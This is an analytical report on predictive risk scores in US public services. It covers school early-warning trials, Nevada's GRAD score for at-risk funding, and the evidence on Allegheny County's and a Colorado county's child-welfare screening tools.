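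The trial could easily have missed a modest effect on grades, so "no detectable effect" is a weaker finding than it sounds. The lottery assigned whole schools, and pupils at the same school resemble one another, so the 37,671 pupils provide much less information than the same number assigned individually would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between schools. With 516 pupils per school and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the trial is about as informative as one that assigned 1,400 pupils individually, before any adjustment for how the schools did in earlier years.

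Only two of the 37 schools carried out the full EWIMS model at a moderate or high level, and eight gave up during the year, according to *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary by REL Midwest, the research centre that prepared the report. Staff struggled to import data, had little time for the work and had to train new team members when others left. Jessica Heppen, who led the study, found it encouraging that schools did better even with limited use. But the parts they skipped might have added nothing. Comparing the two schools that ran the full model with the other 35 would not show whether those parts help, because schools that can run a complicated programme well probably differ in other ways too.

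The second trial gave schools more help. Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, studied 41 high schools. In the programme schools, an on-site facilitator gave a team of staff the indicator data, helped them plan what to do about each struggling pupil and tracked the results. The comparison schools carried on as usual and received $5,000 a year for the two years they took part, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The trial measured ninth-graders' attendance and whether they passed their courses.

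Neither trial measured graduation. The trials found a small fall in chronic absence and, in the Midwestern trial, fewer course failures. The Midwestern trial's design also makes it harder to measure an effect on graduation later, because many of the comparison schools may have had EWIMS for most of the four years or so that ninth-graders take to graduate. The Wisconsin estimate is uncertain, but it does concern graduation itself.

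### What the lottery assigned

Along with a list of names, schools in either programme got a team, meetings, a procedure for choosing help and, in the second trial, a facilitator. The trials estimate the combined effect of all this, compared with whatever the other schools were already doing.

Suppose 20% of pupils fail a course in the comparison schools and 16% do in the programme schools. Suppose 17% would fail in schools that had the same team and facilitator but relied on teachers to name the pupils who worried them. The trial would correctly report that the programme cut the failure rate by 4 percentage points, but the indicators would account for only 1 of those points. To measure the indicators' contribution, researchers would need a third group of schools that had everything except the indicators.

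Another problem is that the outcomes, absence and course failure, are also the indicators that put pupils on the list. Suppose a school flags 100 pupils for absence, and in earlier years 30% of flagged pupils dropped out, compared with 10% of unflagged ones. The school phones their parents every morning, and 40 of the pupils start attending often enough to lose the flag. At the earlier rates, the expected number of dropouts falls from 30 to 22. If absence was causing these 40 to fall behind, eight more pupils may graduate. If they were absent because they had already given up on school, the calls may raise attendance without changing who graduates. The risk estimate falls by the same amount in both cases, so the school would need graduation records, years later, to know which happened.

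A school that uses the flags to ration help also has to decide whether to keep the 40 pupils on the list. They may be doing better only because of the phone calls, in which case their risk without the calls is as high as before. If the school takes them off the list and the calls stop, their absences may return.

### A score that allocates money

Nevada's school budget has this problem. The state gives schools extra money for "at-risk" pupils. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 387.1211* (2022), these were pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, or those who met an alternative measure chosen by the State Board of Education. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) describes how the 2023 education budget replaced family income with a prediction of who would fail to graduate. Nevada law now defines at-risk pupils as the 20% of pupils "most in need of additional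 services and assistance to graduate".

The prediction comes from Infinite Campus, which sells school-records software and has had a contract with the state since 2016, according to Education Week (2024). Its Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means a high risk of not graduating on time. The model uses roughly 70 facts about each pupil, including attendance, grades, behaviour and home circumstances. The Nevada Independent reported that pupils with a score of 72 or less counted as at risk.

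Nevada was the first state to use a machine-learning indicator of need in its school funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's school funding commission. In the 2025 fiscal year, districts and charter schools received an extra $3,294 for each at-risk pupil, or 35% of the basic amount per pupil. They don't receive this money for pupils who already bring in extra funding as English learners or through special education.

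Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show the number of at-risk pupils funded and the amounts paid before and after the change.

| | 2022–23, lunch eligibility | 2023–24, GRAD score | 2024–25, GRAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 271,618 pupils, $66.9m | 63,049 pupils, $197.8m | 60,727 pupils, $200.1m |
| Clark County (Las Vegas) | 214,782 pupils, $51.8m | 52,655 pupils, $165.3m | 52,804 pupils, $174.0m |
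| Washoe County (Reno) | 17,991 pupils, $4.3m | 4,912 pupils, $15.4m | 3,147 pupils, $10.4m |
| Carson City | 2,561 pupils, $0.67m | 289 pupils, $0.91m | 270 pupils, $0.89m |
| Mater Academy of Nevada | 1,951 pupils, $0.47m | 45 pupils, $0.14m | 60 pupils, $0.20m |
| Democracy Prep | 971 pupils, $0.23m | 194 pupils, $0.61m | 496 pupils, $1.63m |

The count of at-risk pupils fell by more than three quarters because the state adopted a narrower definition, not because pupils were doing better. The bottom fifth contained 97,395 pupils in 2023–24, but about 34,000 of them were already funded under another category. Total at-risk funding nearly tripled, and the average payment rose from about $250 to about $3,100 per pupil. Fourteen of the 17 county districts received more at-risk money in the first year of the score than in the year before.

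The losses fell on schools with many poor pupils but few low GRAD scores. Mater Academy, a group of charter schools in Las Vegas, lost 70% of its at-risk money in the first year. At one campus of Somerset Academy, another charter group, more than 250 children were from low-income families and about a dozen were homeless, but none counted as at risk, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times report. Some Clark County schools also had to cut their budgets in autumn 2024 because the district had mistakenly estimated their at-risk money from lunch eligibility instead of the GRAD score, as its interim superintendent acknowledged in a letter quoted by the television station KTNV.

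### Losing the money

The state total does not show how many pupils moved in and out of at-risk status. Tanner and colleagues found that of the 63,047 pupils who counted as at risk in 2022–23, 16,984 lost the status a year later because their GRAD score no longer put them in the bottom fifth. Another 10,428 left the state's public schools, and 1,996 moved into special education or English-learner funding. Among those who stayed and did not move to another category, a third lost their at-risk status in a single year. Meanwhile, 19,055 other pupils gained it because of their scores. In Washoe County, the number of at-risk pupils fell by 36%, and at-risk funding fell by $5 million the following year.

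*Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026), by Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for more school funding, calls this "punishing success" because pupils who improve with the extra resources lose their eligibility. It cites the nearly 17,000 pupils as evidence, but schools had had the money for a few months at most when the state took the second count, around 1 October 2023. Nevada bases each year's funding on the previous October's count, so the first money allocated by the score reached schools in 2023–24. Nearly all the movement between the two counts must therefore have had other causes, such as ordinary swings in attendance and grades, or help that schools were already paying for.

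Later declines are harder to interpret. Clark County's at-risk funding fell from $174.0 million in 2024–25 to $137.3 million in 2025–26, according to the Clark County School District's *Amended Final Budget Fiscal Year 2025-2026*. The second figure is based on the October 2024 count. Schools had had the new money for over a year by then, and some pupils may have improved because of it. But Infinite Campus had also removed race, gender and birth country from the model before the 2024–25 school year, and the district was losing pupils.

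The incentive exists whether or not it explains these numbers. Suppose a school receives about $329,000 for 100 at-risk pupils and spends it on tutoring that lifts 30 of them above the cut-off. The school would lose about $99,000 after the next count, perhaps enough to pay for one of the tutors, even though those pupils' risk without tutoring may be as high as before. A school whose attendance and grades fell would gain money.

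Because the state always funds the bottom fifth, 30 pupils elsewhere replace those who left. If every school improved at the same rate, the cut-off would rise with them and no school would lose money. Schools lose money when they improve faster than the rest. The number of pupils in the bottom fifth also can't show whether the policy is working, because it would be the same even if almost every pupil in Nevada graduated.

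Renee Fairless, who runs Mater Academy, told the New York Times that she was "really punished" for helping children succeed. Her schools offered tutoring and sent food home with pupils at weekends, which may have kept the pupils' scores up. But the schools' count collapsed when the definition changed, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the loss was due to past success. Under an earlier Nevada grant with a similar flaw, a principal said parents had asked why the school didn't "let it slide a year and get funding back". This shows that people notice such incentives, but it isn't evidence that any school has acted on them.

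### What the state has done since

In March 2024 the state's funding commission voted in favour of removing the rule that a fixed fifth of pupils qualify and letting the State Board decide the number every two years, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026). In May 2026 the change was still one of four possible subjects for the single bill the commission may request. A State Board subcommittee has also been looking at alternatives to the score, such as homelessness, foster care and direct certification, which identifies poor pupils from their families' enrolment in assistance programmes. Under a 2025 law, no new measure could take effect before the 2026–27 school year, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025).

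Direct certification would make the payments steadier, because 12% of pupils would have lost at-risk status through a change in their certification between the two counts, compared with 27% through a change in GRAD score. Improved grades also wouldn't reduce a school's funding. But the at-risk group would be more than twice as large, so the same budget would provide less than half as much per pupil. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records requests to explore smoothing the payments over several years and building an index that would approximate the GRAD score with fewer variables. Smoothing would let a school keep some of the money for longer after its pupils improved, but it would also delay money to schools where pupils were getting worse.

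No published study has measured whether the GRAD score, or the money it directs, has changed graduation in Nevada. Tanner and colleagues did not study the effect of at-risk funding. They did estimate the effect of extra support for schools with one star, the state's lowest rating, by comparing schools on either side of the cut-off for that rating. In Clark County, the support raised at-risk pupils' maths scores by an estimated 0.20 standard deviations, which was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The estimate for English was 0.08 and not significant. These estimates cover only test scores after one year, and schools received the support because of their star rating, not the GRAD score.

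Wisconsin's regression discontinuity would not work well in Nevada. The state pays the school or district, which may spend the money on all its pupils, so pupils with scores of 72 and 73 in the same school could show no difference even if the money helped them. It would be better to compare schools that have many pupils just below the line with otherwise similar schools that have many just above it. The first pupils whose schools could have received the money throughout their four years of high school are due to graduate in 2027.

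## Allegheny County's child-welfare screening score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home. The agency that uses the score also helps decide that outcome, whereas a warning label in school may help or hinder a pupil, who still has to earn the diploma. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, introduced the tool in August 2016. It was the first automated risk model to guide child-protection decisions, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

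### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours report suspected maltreatment, and Pennsylvania sorts the reports into two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, and the county must investigate all of them. General Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly allege neglect. The county's call screeners can screen a GPS report in, which means accepting it for investigation, or screen it out. About four in five reports are GPS reports. The tool scores both kinds, but the county uses the score only in decisions about GPS reports.

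Before 2016, screeners could look up a family in the county's data warehouse but had little guidance on how to use what they found. Now they read the allegations and then run the tool, which uses hundreds of facts about everyone named in the report but does not use race as a predictor. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of past cases, so a 20 puts a child in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the household.

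The first version of the tool combined two models and displayed the higher of their scores. One model predicted removal from home within two years, and the other predicted whether a child whose report was screened out would be reported again. The second version, launched in November 2018, kept only the removal model because repeated reports could come from a custody dispute and because reporting was the most racially uneven step in the process (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The developers dropped records of welfare benefits, whose format had changed, and added birth records and the allegations themselves. They kept records of child-welfare involvement, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health services. The new model's AUC was 0.76 (0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others). The AUC reported for the first version, about 0.77 to 0.78, was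 too high because siblings could appear in both the training and test data.

The county attached default decisions to the scores. If any child scores 18 or more and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and only a supervisor can screen the report out. This protocol applied to 24% of reports when the county introduced the second version. A low-risk protocol recommends screening out low-scoring reports about older children. In October 2019, the county widened it to cover scores of 12 or lower where every child is at least seven.

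### An agency decision as the label

Caseworkers seek a removal and a judge orders it, normally after an investigation, and the tool influences whom the county investigates. For any group of children,

P(removal) = P(screened in) × P(removal | screened in) + P(screened out) × P(removal | screened out).

Raw figures in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) show how much the first factor could matter. The evaluation applied the later model to children reported before the tool existed. Screeners accepted 51% of the GPS reports about children in the high-risk group. The county removed 12.4% of those children from their homes within 180 days, compared with 7.1% of the high-risk children whose reports were screened out. The removal rate for the two groups combined was 9.7%.

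Under the tool, the share screened in rose to 82%. If investigations explained the whole difference between 12.4% and 7.1%, this increase alone would have raised the removal rate to 11.4%, although no child was in more danger. The true effect would be smaller, because screeners also picked out the more serious reports. But if investigations lead to some removals that would not otherwise happen, high scores are partly self-fulfilling and look more accurate than they are.

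The developers trained the second version only on the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated. The score therefore estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, which differs from the child's risk of harm without intervention. A family may score high because its children are in danger, or because caseworkers removed children from similar families too readily in the past. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may predict "institutionalized or system response rather than the true underlying risk". The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nonetheless describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years".

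The county does not show the score to investigators or later caseworkers, so it cannot directly influence their decisions about removing a child, the outcome it predicts. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners also work in a central office and have little contact with the investigators in the regional offices. But the score may still have reached some investigators. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that in 2018 the county gave it to the field-screening unit, which visits some homes before the county decides whether to investigate. They also describe a "one caseworker" model, in which the worker who screened in a report also investigated it.

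A family's score can also affect its later scores, even if nobody who handles the case after screening sees it. The predictors include the family's past contact with the agency, so an investigation today can raise the score at the next report.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

While the first version was in use, a software fault let researchers see whether screeners follow a wrong score. Some database queries wrongly returned zero for facts about a family, so the tool displayed wrong scores, though most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared the displayed and correct scores with the screeners' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that spans the tool's launch.

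The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as its staff can handle, but the mix of screened-in reports changed. Among reports whose correct score called for a "mandatory" screen-in (a default that a supervisor could override), the rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, screeners accepted almost 60% of those scored too low and about 30% of the rest. Among the accepted reports that led to a visit, investigators opened cases for more than half of those scored too low and 15% of the others. Screeners accepted 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly flagged for mandatory acceptance, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

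This is good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. Screeners had the caller's account and could still see the correct records in the data warehouse, so someone who ignored the score altogether would have produced much the same pattern. Screeners also corrected for scores that were too low more than for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that they discounted scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. The false flags may have drawn some families into investigations, since 57% is well above the overall rate of 45%. We can't tell how many, because the fault did not occur at random.

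Among reports that should have been mandatory screen-ins, screeners accepted about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. So it is unclear why the screen-in rate for these reports rose by 13 percentage points after the launch. The tool may have prompted staff to look more closely at family histories, or another change at the time may have been responsible.

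### What changed after the launch

The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. The first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action or received another report within 60 days. Accuracy by this measure rose after the tool's launch, but the gain partly faded. Both criteria depend on what the agency or the people around a family do, so neither measures harm directly.

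The second evaluation compared about 31,000 children named in GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 20,000 named in reports from late October 2019 to early October 2020. It followed them for 180 days and used CPS reports, which the tool could not screen out, as a second comparison. The adjusted figures in the table account for children's risk category, age, race, sex and history of reports, among other things.

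| Percentage of children, before → after | GPS, adjusted | GPS, raw | CPS, adjusted | CPS, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 46.6 → 48.3 | 45.4 → 49.7 | always | always |
| Case opened after screen-in | 40.0 → 32.0 | 36.8 → 38.7 | 20.4 → 16.6 | 16.9 → 17.3 |
| New report within 180 days of screen-in | 28.2 → 26.9 | 23.4 → 30.0 | 24.5 → 25.5 | 21.7 → 27.5 |
| Removal within 180 days of screen-in | 8.0 → 5.3 | 7.7 → 6.8 | 4.4 → 2.9 | 4.2 → 4.3 |

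The clearest change was in whom the county investigated. After adjustment, the screen-in rate rose by about 2 percentage points overall. It rose by 21 points in the high-risk group, from 56% to 77%, and fell by 7 points in the group that qualified for the low-risk protocol. Screeners followed the defaults more often than not.

The tool's effect on later outcomes is less clear. Case openings fell by 8 percentage points, or 20%, among investigated GPS children. They also fell by 18% among CPS children, although the county did not use the tool to decide whether to investigate them. Removals fell by a third in both groups, so the tool seems to have reduced removals only when the declines are measured in percentage points. GPS removals fell by 2.7 points and CPS removals by 1.5, a difference of 1.2 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from a GPS decline roughly 3.0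 points larger than the CPS decline to one 0.6 points smaller.

The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, gives a more favourable account. It describes the fall in CPS removals as smaller and not statistically significant, but the p-value it cites, 0.801, comes from the raw comparison, in which removals rose slightly. The adjusted fall was borderline significant, with an interval from −2.9 to 0.0.

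Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also looked at whether children had a new report that screeners accepted. The chance of this rose by 3.8 percentage points for children whose first report had been screened in and fell by 2.8 points for those whose first report had been screened out. The evaluators took this as a sign that screeners were sorting families more accurately. However, the tool scores the second report as well as the first, and a family's score probably changes little in six months. Families with high scores would therefore tend to be screened in twice, and those with low scores screened out twice, even if the score did not predict danger. The chance of a new accepted report also rose by 4.1 points among CPS children, whose first report the tool did not affect.

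### Comparing two periods three years apart

The adjusted and raw figures often show opposite changes because children's scores rose between the two periods. The high-risk group grew from 22% to 25% of GPS children and from 19% to 25% of CPS children. If children really were in more danger by 2019, the adjustment is right, and the agency opened fewer cases and removed fewer children than it would have in the earlier period at the same level of danger.

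But record-keeping may explain some of the rise. Until January 2015 the county deleted many old reports, especially CPS reports, when the state did, but after that it kept them. Children reported in 2019 could therefore have longer recorded histories, and higher scores, than children with identical lives reported in 2015. Matching them by score would then compare the later children with earlier ones who were in more danger, and removals would appear to fall even if nothing had changed. This is an inference, but it would explain why CPS removals fell by a third after adjustment but did not fall in the unadjusted figures.

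The county changed many other practices. Around the launch, it narrowed mandatory home visits before screening from children under seven to children under four. In September 2017 it began to investigate new reports about families with an open case, most of which it had previously screened out. In March 2019 it stopped automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its sixtieth day. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for some of these changes and excluded investigations that ran to 60 days, but they warn that the tool's effect cannot be fully separated from the effects of the other changes. But neither De-Arteaga and colleagues nor Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of any other relevant change at the time of the launch.

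The pandemic then closed schools and disrupted social services. The evaluation controls for whether a child was reported on or after 15 March 2020, but this does not fully account for the pandemic's effect on outcomes measured over the 180 days after a report. The later period began on 27 October 2019, and even children reported that day were followed until late April 2020. Every child in the later group was therefore followed into the pandemic, including those the evaluation treats as reported before it.

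Randomly assigning GPS reports to be screened with or without the score would have avoided most of these problems. The evaluators say this was not possible in Allegheny, although researchers later ran such a trial in Colorado.

### What fewer removals could mean

If the fall in removals was real, it could have three explanations. Investigations might have brought families help that made their homes safe enough for the children to stay. Caseworkers might have stopped removing children who had never needed it. Or the county might have raised its threshold for removal and left some children in danger who would once have gone into foster care. The third explanation would have to be wrong for the fall to be evidence of safety, which is how Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treat it.

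The lower removal rate also has an arithmetical explanation, because the tool changed which children were investigated. Among high-risk GPS children, the raw removal rate after a screen-in fell from 12.4% to 9.3%. Suppose the extra children screened in under the tool were like those whose reports screeners had previously screened out, 7.1% of whom were removed anyway. Adding them to the investigated group would lower its removal rate to 10.3%, accounting for about two thirds of the observed fall, even if no child's outcome changed.

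Counting all high-risk GPS children, whether or not the county investigated them, avoids this problem. The share removed fell from 9.7% to 8.2% in that group, and from 4.8% to 3.8% among GPS children at all risk levels. These are raw figures, and the reasons for the declines remain unknown.

The reason matters for retraining. The records behind the second version ended in July 2016, the day before the launch, so the tool had not influenced its labels. A model trained on later investigations would give lower estimates for high-scoring children, as in the school example. If caseworkers had stopped making needless removals, the lower estimates would be an improvement. If investigations had protected the children, the lower estimates might lead screeners to withdraw that protection. If the county had become less willing to act, the lower estimates would wrongly suggest that the children were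 safer.

### Racial gaps

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 93,650 reports made between 2010 and September 2019, an end date that allowed six months of follow-up before the pandemic. Two of the three authors built the tool, and they disclose this in the paper. About half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black.

Before the launch, screeners accepted General Protective Services reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those involving White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%, after the launch. It later widened again, though not to its original size. The narrowing lasted among high-risk reports, where screeners have less discretion because the default is to investigate. The gap among those reports shrank by 6 points, or about 65%.

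The gap in removals within three months narrowed by an estimated 1.7 points, or 48%, after allowing for changes in the gap among CPS reports. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.5 to 0.1 points, so the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The county has publicised a larger reduction of 73%, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) took from an earlier draft of the same research. That figure covers only reports that screeners accepted, and the tool changed which reports they accepted, whereas the 48% covers all GPS reports.

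In the Stanford evaluation, adjusted removals after a GPS screen-in fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for Black children and from 7.3% to 5.9% for White children. The narrower gap does not necessarily mean fairer treatment. As Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out, nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap in the records could hide a wider gap in who gets protection.

Rittenhouse and colleagues try to address this by counting mistakes. They call a report a false negative if screeners screened it out and the county removed a child within the next six months. False negatives fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool caught serious cases that screeners used to miss. They acknowledge that the measure assumes removals are justified. The rate would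 also fall if screeners investigated more of the families whose children the county was going to remove anyway, because a removal after a screen-in doesn't count as a false negative.

### A check against hospital injuries

Hospitals record injuries whether or not the child-welfare agency decides to act. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked the county's reports to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, where most of the county's children are treated. Among 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016, they compared the highest-scoring 5% with the lower-scoring half. These reports came before the tool's launch, so it could not have affected the injuries.

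| Hospital encounters per 1,000 children | Highest 5% | Lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The score therefore contains information about harm as well as about the agency's habits. This is the best evidence in the tool's favour on the label problem. But it does not show that the score predicts harm as well as it predicts removal, and most neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Hospital diagnoses of abuse also depend partly on the agency, because an investigation can lead to a medical examination, and a doctor who knows that a family is under investigation may be more likely to record an injury as abuse. Injuries from any cause are less affected by this problem, and for them the difference is threefold instead of tenfold.

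The researchers used cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a link between scores and cancer would suggest that high-scoring children visit hospital more or differ in some other way. They found no association overall. The developers' report on the second version repeated the test separately by race, comparing children who met the high-risk criteria with the rest. Among children who were not Black, the odds of a later cancer encounter were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.43. The ratio for injuries from abuse was 1.60. With so many comparisons, the cancer result may be due to chance, but the score failed the placebo test for this group. The score passed among Black children, for whom the ratio was 0.90 for cancer and 1.23 for injuries from abuse. The lower ratio for injuries also means that the score was less informative about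 the danger to Black children than about the danger to others.

The hospital check tested the score's ranking. It can't show whether using the score has prevented any injuries, because the records end before the county began using it.

### The critics and the county

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known early criticism in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. The county's data come largely from public services, which poor families use more than rich ones do. Private therapy does not appear in the data warehouse, for example, so a family that relies on public services has a longer record there than one that pays privately. On this view, the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger. The second version no longer uses benefit records, but the developers removed them because the data had changed, and the tool still uses the other public records.

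The American Civil Liberties Union examined the tool with statisticians from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023), which Marissa Gerchick co-wrote, argues that the tool is less useful than it appears and overestimates the danger that families pose.

The tool's documents lend some support to the second charge. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children by design, but the high-risk protocol covered 24% of reports, probably because each household receives the score of its highest-scoring child. A family with four children therefore has four chances to reach 18. Reports involving Black children tend to name more children, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so this rule may raise Black families' scores relative to those of White families. The label "high risk" also applies to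 a group in which more than 90% of children were not removed from home within 180 days.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes other complaints from families and staff in its 2024 review of the research. In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, many participants thought such tools widened surveillance and perpetuated racism, and that families would be better off with the money. Some screeners felt pressure to agree with the score. They did not know how the tool weighed the data, and a few reran it with slightly altered details to find out.

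The department replies that the evidence does not support many of these fears. It says that screeners keep their discretion, supervisors regularly override the defaults, and racial gaps have narrowed. It also argues that critics should compare the tool with the alternatives, and cites a California study in which 75% of the children whom a similar model rated riskiest went into foster care, compared with 50% for a checklist used by caseworkers. It is fair to ask for a comparison with human judgement, but foster care is again the agency's own decision, so the California figures can't show whether the model was better at finding children in danger.

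The county's website still describes the tool as in use and mentions no plans to withdraw it. But the outcomes in the Stanford evaluation end in March 2021, and the data in Rittenhouse and colleagues' study end earlier. Rittenhouse is now studying children at the high-risk cut-off, much as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin, although in Allegheny County the cut-off determines whether an investigation is the default.

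## Experiments that gave or withheld a child-protection score

Allegheny County gave all its screeners the score at the same time, so researchers had to compare the periods before and after, when much else had also changed. From November 2020 to March 2022, a county in Colorado instead randomly chose which families' scores its staff could see. Using hospital records, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that children whose scores were available had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Yet staff investigated no more families than before and did not prioritise those with high scores.

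### The Colorado trial

On weekday mornings, teams of about six social workers in the county decide which reports of maltreatment to screen in. They hear the allegation, look up the family's history, take notes and discuss the case until they agree. They screen in about 30% of reports.

During the trial, staff could also open a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model's AUC was 0.76. It used several hundred facts, mainly about the household's past contact with child protection, but not the new allegation. Staff could look up nearly all of these facts themselves. The investigators who later visited the families did not have access to the tool.

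The lottery assigned whole families, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a score was available, teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time. The main estimates compare all children whose scores were available with all those whose scores were hidden. Because teams didn't look at every available score, these estimates probably understate the effect of reading one.

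The Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, which built the tool, supplied the scores and the assignments but made some mistakes. It overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. Its attempt to fix this made large sibling groups with no recorded mother more likely to have their scores shown, and the analysis adjusts for that. Another 80 children switched from hidden to visible scores partway through the experiment. The two groups were still similar in their earlier hospital visits, history of reports and other characteristics.

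The table shows hospital visits starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can lead to a medical examination. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Visits per 100 children | Score hidden | Change when score available | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to 1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to 0.3 |
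| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to 1.7 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to 0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to 0.2 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to 0.5 |

Injury visits fell by 21%, with an interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 29%, which the introduction reports as 6 percentage points. These figures seem to come from children reported in the first year of the trial, whom Grimon and Mills could follow for longer. They had not planned that comparison, and their conclusion uses the 21% figure.

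All six estimates are in the direction of less harm, but none is significant at the usual 5% level. To gain precision, Grimon and Mills averaged the six outcomes into a harm index, which fell by 0.050 standard deviations (95% interval 0.001 to 0.099). They had chosen the outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results, although counting each visit once gave a p-value of 0.10. The effect is also not significant if the 80 children who switched groups are assumed to have come to no harm.

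Much of the fall may come from a few children in serious trouble. The share in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children. Children in this group had scores between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. If those 20 would otherwise have averaged about 6 standard deviations above average, keeping them near the average would account for the whole improvement. That would be a valuable achievement for a child-protection agency, but a result that depends on so few children needs repeating elsewhere.

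### Why hospital records matter

The trial would have found no clear effect on children's safety if it had measured safety only by repeat reports and removals. About 61% of children whose scores were hidden had another report. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower among children whose scores were shown, a difference well within the margin of error. Removals were 0.3 points higher than the 3.5% rate among children whose scores were hidden, also within the margin of error. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

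These outcomes are also hard to interpret. If better-chosen investigations reach more children in danger, removals may rise at first even as the children become safer. A repeat report may mean that a child has come to harm or that a teacher is watching more closely. Grimon and Mills found that repeat reports from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but combining them could hide a real improvement.

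The hospital records used in the Allegheny injury check depend much less on the agency's own decisions. The score could still look protective if families had become less willing to take their children to hospital, but the total number of hospital visits hardly changed and less urgent visits rose slightly. The researchers also found no significant difference in cancer visits, which they used as a placebo test, but such visits were too rare for the test to be very informative.

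### The same number of investigations for different children

In both groups, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to have come from using the scores to find the riskiest families. The law partly explains the similar rates. Teams must investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse in the family, even if the family has no history, and can't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children also had an open case already or a recent investigation.

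When the score was available, the teams seem to have chosen differently among children with similar scores. The harm index for children whose reports they screened out was 0.06 lower than when the score was hidden, a difference barely significant at the 10% level. The lottery had made children with available and hidden scores alike on average, and the agency left screened-out children alone in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score sent more of the riskier children to investigation. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was hidden. They did not normally know whether the team had seen a score, which makes it less likely that they found more injuries because they looked harder.

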